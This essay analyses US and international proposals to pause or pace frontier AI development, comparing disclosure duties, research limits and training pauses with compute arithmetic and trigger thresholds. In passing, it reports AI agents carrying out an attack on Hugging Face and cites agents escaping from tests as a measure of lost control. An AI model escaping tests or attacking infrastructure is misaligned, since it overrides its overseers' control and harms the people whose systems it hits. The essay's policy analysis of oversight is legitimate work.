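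Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a six-month pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to make later models safe would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show the faults that researchers need to understand, so he thinks an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. He is probably right about safety research, but governments could have used the six months to start building the inspection tools they still lack.

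The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter, published a shorter statement in October 2025 that more than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The ban would have no fixed end date, and neither condition comes with a test, so people could argue indefinitely about whether scientists had reached a consensus.

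The next month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, drafted an international agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Members would have to declare any cluster more powerful than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

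At a realistic 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. A cluster too small to declare could therefore hardly exceed the main limit, though it could reach the lower one in about 18 days. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to check, including work on more efficient training. The draft acknowledges that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

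### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September would ban superintelligence permanently and pause "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had rules for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, the Associated Press reports. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolution.

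Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. On 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* applied the term to any system that could match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. That wording might have outlawed products already on sale, since current models match people at coding, mathematics and many written examinations. The sponsors' later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, limited the term to systems that exceed human performance across "most domains".

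Both versions also cover a system capable enough to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. This second test would apply to a system that was mediocre at most things but extremely good at hacking or designing viruses.

A ban that depends on what a finished system can do is hard to obey, because developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it. The temporary pause would matter more in practice, since it would stop the training. But the sponsors' one-page summary doesn't define "advanced," and inspectors can check compliance with a pause only as well as they can apply a definition. As with Khanna's ban, an administration could also prolong the pause indefinitely by never finishing the new department.

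Sanders had already proposed halting the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards, in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. This moratorium would be easy to enforce because building sites are easy to find, but it is poorly targeted. A developer could keep automating its research with the chips it already has, while everyone who wanted to use AI for something else competed for the remaining chips.

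### Calls for the means to slow down

The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier in July 2026 asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, because society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Even someone who expects never to need those tools could sign this, which helps to explain why the signatories listed by Willison include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

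Amodei's September essay is more specific but still rules out a halt. His plan begins with outside evaluators inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. He says some of this coordination would need government support because it is legally difficult. Presumably, the difficulty is that competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, which could include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026).

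His November proposals come closer to a pause. They include safety thresholds that a company must meet before making its models more capable, so a company that didn't meet them would have to stop. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, until January 2027, to improve its security, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

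Critics doubt both the plan and the person proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of the November essay but judged Anthropic by its lobbying. According to Common Dreams, he said the only federal bill the company had backed was an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and stopped the government from blocking a dangerous model unless catastrophic harm was imminent. If Anthropic lobbies in 2027 for a bill as strong as Amodei's outline, Bullock's criticism will be much weaker.

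### Disclosure, research limits and pauses compared

The table describes a typical rule of each type. Particular bills differ, and several combine two of them.

| | Disclosure duty | Research limit | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Nothing | Some or all automated AI research | Development of more capable models, whoever or whatever does the work |
| What triggers it | A filing date or a reportable event | A cap, a covered activity or a regulator's finding | The law taking effect, or a danger sign agreed in advance |
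| How visible a breach is | Low without inspections | Low, because automated experiments look like other computing | High for very large training runs, low for small runs and research |
| What work continues | All of it | Research by people, large training runs, sales of existing models | Sales and applications of existing models, and usually safety research |
| Cost if the danger proves unreal | Staff time and perhaps some leaked secrets | Slower progress, though companies can partly make up for it by other means | Later medicines, discoveries and growth, and possibly a lost lead |
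| Protection if the danger proves real | Earlier warning, which helps only if somebody acts on it | A slower feedback loop or better human oversight, but nothing against a dangerous model that people design | The most time, if the pause also covers research and foreign rivals |
| Dependence on other countries | Slight | Moderate, and greater the longer the limit lasts | Heavy, unless the pause is short or the lead is long |

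### How much a training limit can stop

A limit on training runs is much easier to check than a limit on automated research, because one enormous computing job is harder to hide than thousands of small ones. But a training limit also stops large models designed entirely by people, which don't involve self-improvement.

A pause on training is harder to evade by changing methods than a limit on research. Under a research limit, a company could use its idle chips for a bigger training run, which a pause would forbid.

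However, a limit on the size of training runs doesn't stop researchers from making each run more productive. If runs grow in line with the stock of chips, about 3.3-fold a year, and efficiency triples each year, effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. Freezing the size of runs leaves only the threefold gain from efficiency, so what would have been a year's progress takes about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3).

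Suppose that automated research raises the growth in efficiency from threefold to tenfold a year. Effective computing power would again grow tenfold a year, even with the freeze in force. Inspectors could confirm that nobody had broken the training limit while models improved as quickly as before. This calculation makes generous assumptions about automated research, since some discoveries only help in very large runs, and researchers may need large runs to make others. But it shows why a pause tied only to training compute would be weakest when automated research speeds up progress, which is the case that most worries people about self-improvement.

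A regulator could lower the permitted size of training runs as efficiency rose, if it could measure the rise. Otherwise, a pause meant to stop self-improvement has to restrict research too, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does. Such a pause has the same problem with hidden experiments as any other limit on research.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* combines the two approaches in domestic law. The advocacy group would require a licence for training runs above 10^25 operations and another for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. A data centre just under that size would have to run continuously for more than three years to reach the training threshold, so the two limits work well together. The plan also says that AI systems should not "improve or develop other AI systems", whatever their size. This ban would still apply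 if better algorithms let developers build advanced systems with less computation than the limits allow, but it makes no exception for hyperparameter search or for a model that writes training data, both of which are routine.

### Would reports only document a loss of control?

Supporters of a pause object that accurately reporting a disaster does not prevent it. Sanders compares AI development to racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. If a reporting law had been in force in July, officials might have learned of the attack on Hugging Face sooner, but the agents would still have carried it out.

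Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project take the objection further. They warn that if scientists cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, regulating models one by one could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as quoted by Common Dreams. More data would not help much if nobody knew how to interpret it.

This is a good argument against relying on predictions of what a model will do. It is a weaker argument against relying on facts about a company's current control, such as the share of its agents' work that anyone examined or the number of agents that escaped from tests. A pause would eventually need the same uncertain science, because the new department would have to judge which models were safe enough to allow.

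A disclosure duty lets a company keep working while experts argue about the evidence, but a pause stops the work until they are satisfied. For someone who thinks a single mistake could be fatal, this difference matters more than anything the company discloses.

Critics of a halt reply that waiting would also lead to deaths. Amodei believes that AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, a one-year halt could mean roughly another year of deaths from each disease. The halt would cause those deaths even if AI had never been dangerous. His forecast is very optimistic, and existing models could still help medical researchers during a pause, but a long halt would almost certainly delay some treatments.

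A pause could also end in a sudden jump in the effective computing power used to train models. Suppose the law limits training runs for two years while chips and efficiency keep improving at the rates above. When the limit ends, a developer could train a model with about 98 times (9.9 × 9.9) the effective computing power of the last one permitted. Without the pause, it would have built several models in between and learned from the faults of each. Even if all efficiency research had stopped, the extra chips alone would allow an 11-fold jump.

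Legislators could reduce the rush by raising the limit gradually. If the regulator tripled the permitted size of runs at the end of the pause and again every three months, five increases over a year would cover the 98-fold gap. Companies might also buy fewer chips during a pause, since they would have no better models to sell. But gradual release works only if the government controls how the pause ends. If a new administration cancelled the pause in a day, or one country left an international agreement, developers would have a strong incentive to use all the chips they had saved up.

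### What other countries do

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, no matter what the others do, although all might prefer that everyone slowed down. A US law can solve this problem between American companies, but not between American and Chinese ones.

How long one country can slow down before its rivals catch up depends on its lead. If American developers are L months ahead and reduce their speed by a fraction s, while their rivals continue at the old American speed, the lead lasts L ÷ s months. A complete halt would use up an eight-month lead in eight months, while a 25% slowdown would use it up in 32. The lead would last longer if the rivals depended on copying American methods, because they would have less to copy.

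Amodei rejects a pause because of concern about China, AI's benefits, and his belief that companies can build it safely. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the concern about China applies only to a halt that China does not join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everyone. Amodei had said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, but that is not the same as supporting a halt. Zvi also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks the technology can be built safely, or how he would realise that it could not. How he would realise this is the most serious question, because his promise to stop if he changed his mind depends on the answer.

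Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in a joint slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. That suspicion is easy to understand, because Amodei's plan would also restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Chip controls would give American developers more time to be careful, but they would also make it harder to persuade Beijing that a slowdown was meant for everyone's safety.

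### Using disclosure as a trigger

A government could pass one law that requires reports now, limits research if the reports contain certain findings, and pauses development if the limit fails. IFP's plan for pacing is also conditional, but it would use incentives to move resources instead of ordering a halt.

Companies have promised conditional pauses before. Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their safeguards could not keep up, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 and weakened it in February 2026. Each company decided for itself whether it had reached the point where it had to stop.

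The Frontier Act, as introduced, would let the commerce secretary decide whether to suspend development, but only if the danger was imminent. The secretary could use this power against a danger nobody had foreseen. But a secretary under pressure from the industry, or from a president who thinks the danger is a hoax, could always find that a risk was not yet imminent. A numerical trigger leaves less room for that if Congress settles the details before anyone knows which company will be affected.

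The most important detail is what counts as evidence that a company is losing control. Suppose the law specifies two signs: agents use more than half of the company's research computing power, and staff examine less than 5 per cent of what the agents produce. Assume that each sign appears in 80 per cent of the quarters when a company is losing control and in 5 per cent of other quarters, and that the two signs' errors are independent. Five developers reporting quarterly would file 20 reports a year in total.

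| What the law requires | Chance of catching a real loss of control | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either sign | 96 per cent | About two a year |
| Both signs | 64 per cent | About one in 20 years |

The numbers are invented, and real errors would often be related because one mislabelled log could affect both figures. But the numbers support a law with two stages. Either sign would bring inspectors into the company, and a false alarm at that stage would waste a few weeks of work. A halt would require both signs, or one sign and a finding by the inspectors. Companies would also have less incentive to manipulate the figures, because a company that kept one low could still be inspected over the other.

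Inspections may also be too slow. If a company crossed a threshold on Monday 1 March 2027, a rule like ARI's would require a report by Friday 5 March. Inspectors might arrive by 15 March and finish on the 29th, four weeks after the change. That is quick for a government, but in an essay for the blog Noahpinion, Fist and Khan say they cannot rule out jumps in ability as large as the one from Anthropic's Mythos model happening every week. At that rate, there would be four such jumps before the inspectors finished. The law could therefore forbid the company to start any new large training run until then. A false alarm would then cause a four-week delay, shorter than the six-week delay Anthropic chose for its own next model.

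Congress would also have to agree beforehand on:

- what happens if a company files late or not at all (treating a missing report as a crossed threshold would remove the reward for silence);
- which work stops, which continues and where the idle chips may go;
- what evidence ends the halt, who judges it and how quickly the limits then rise;
- whether the halt would still apply if a foreign developer was about to overtake the company.

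Foreign competition may be the hardest issue to settle. If a halt ended whenever a rival came close, companies would search for evidence of Chinese progress, and some of it would be exaggerated. But a president would probably cancel the halt in the first crisis if its terms made no allowance for rivals. One compromise would allow the president to suspend the halt only by giving Congress the evidence of a rival's progress, and the suspension would end automatically after 60 days unless Congress voted to extend it. The United States and China could later adopt the same thresholds, but each would need a way to check the other's reports.

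Companies would want the thresholds set too high ever to be reached, and supporters of a ban would want them low enough to stop work on the first day. A regulator could set them much better after a year of compulsory reports, but a dangerous acceleration might begin during that year. Congress could set provisional thresholds in the statute and let the regulator revise them after the first four quarterly reports, though loosening them would require a vote of Congress.
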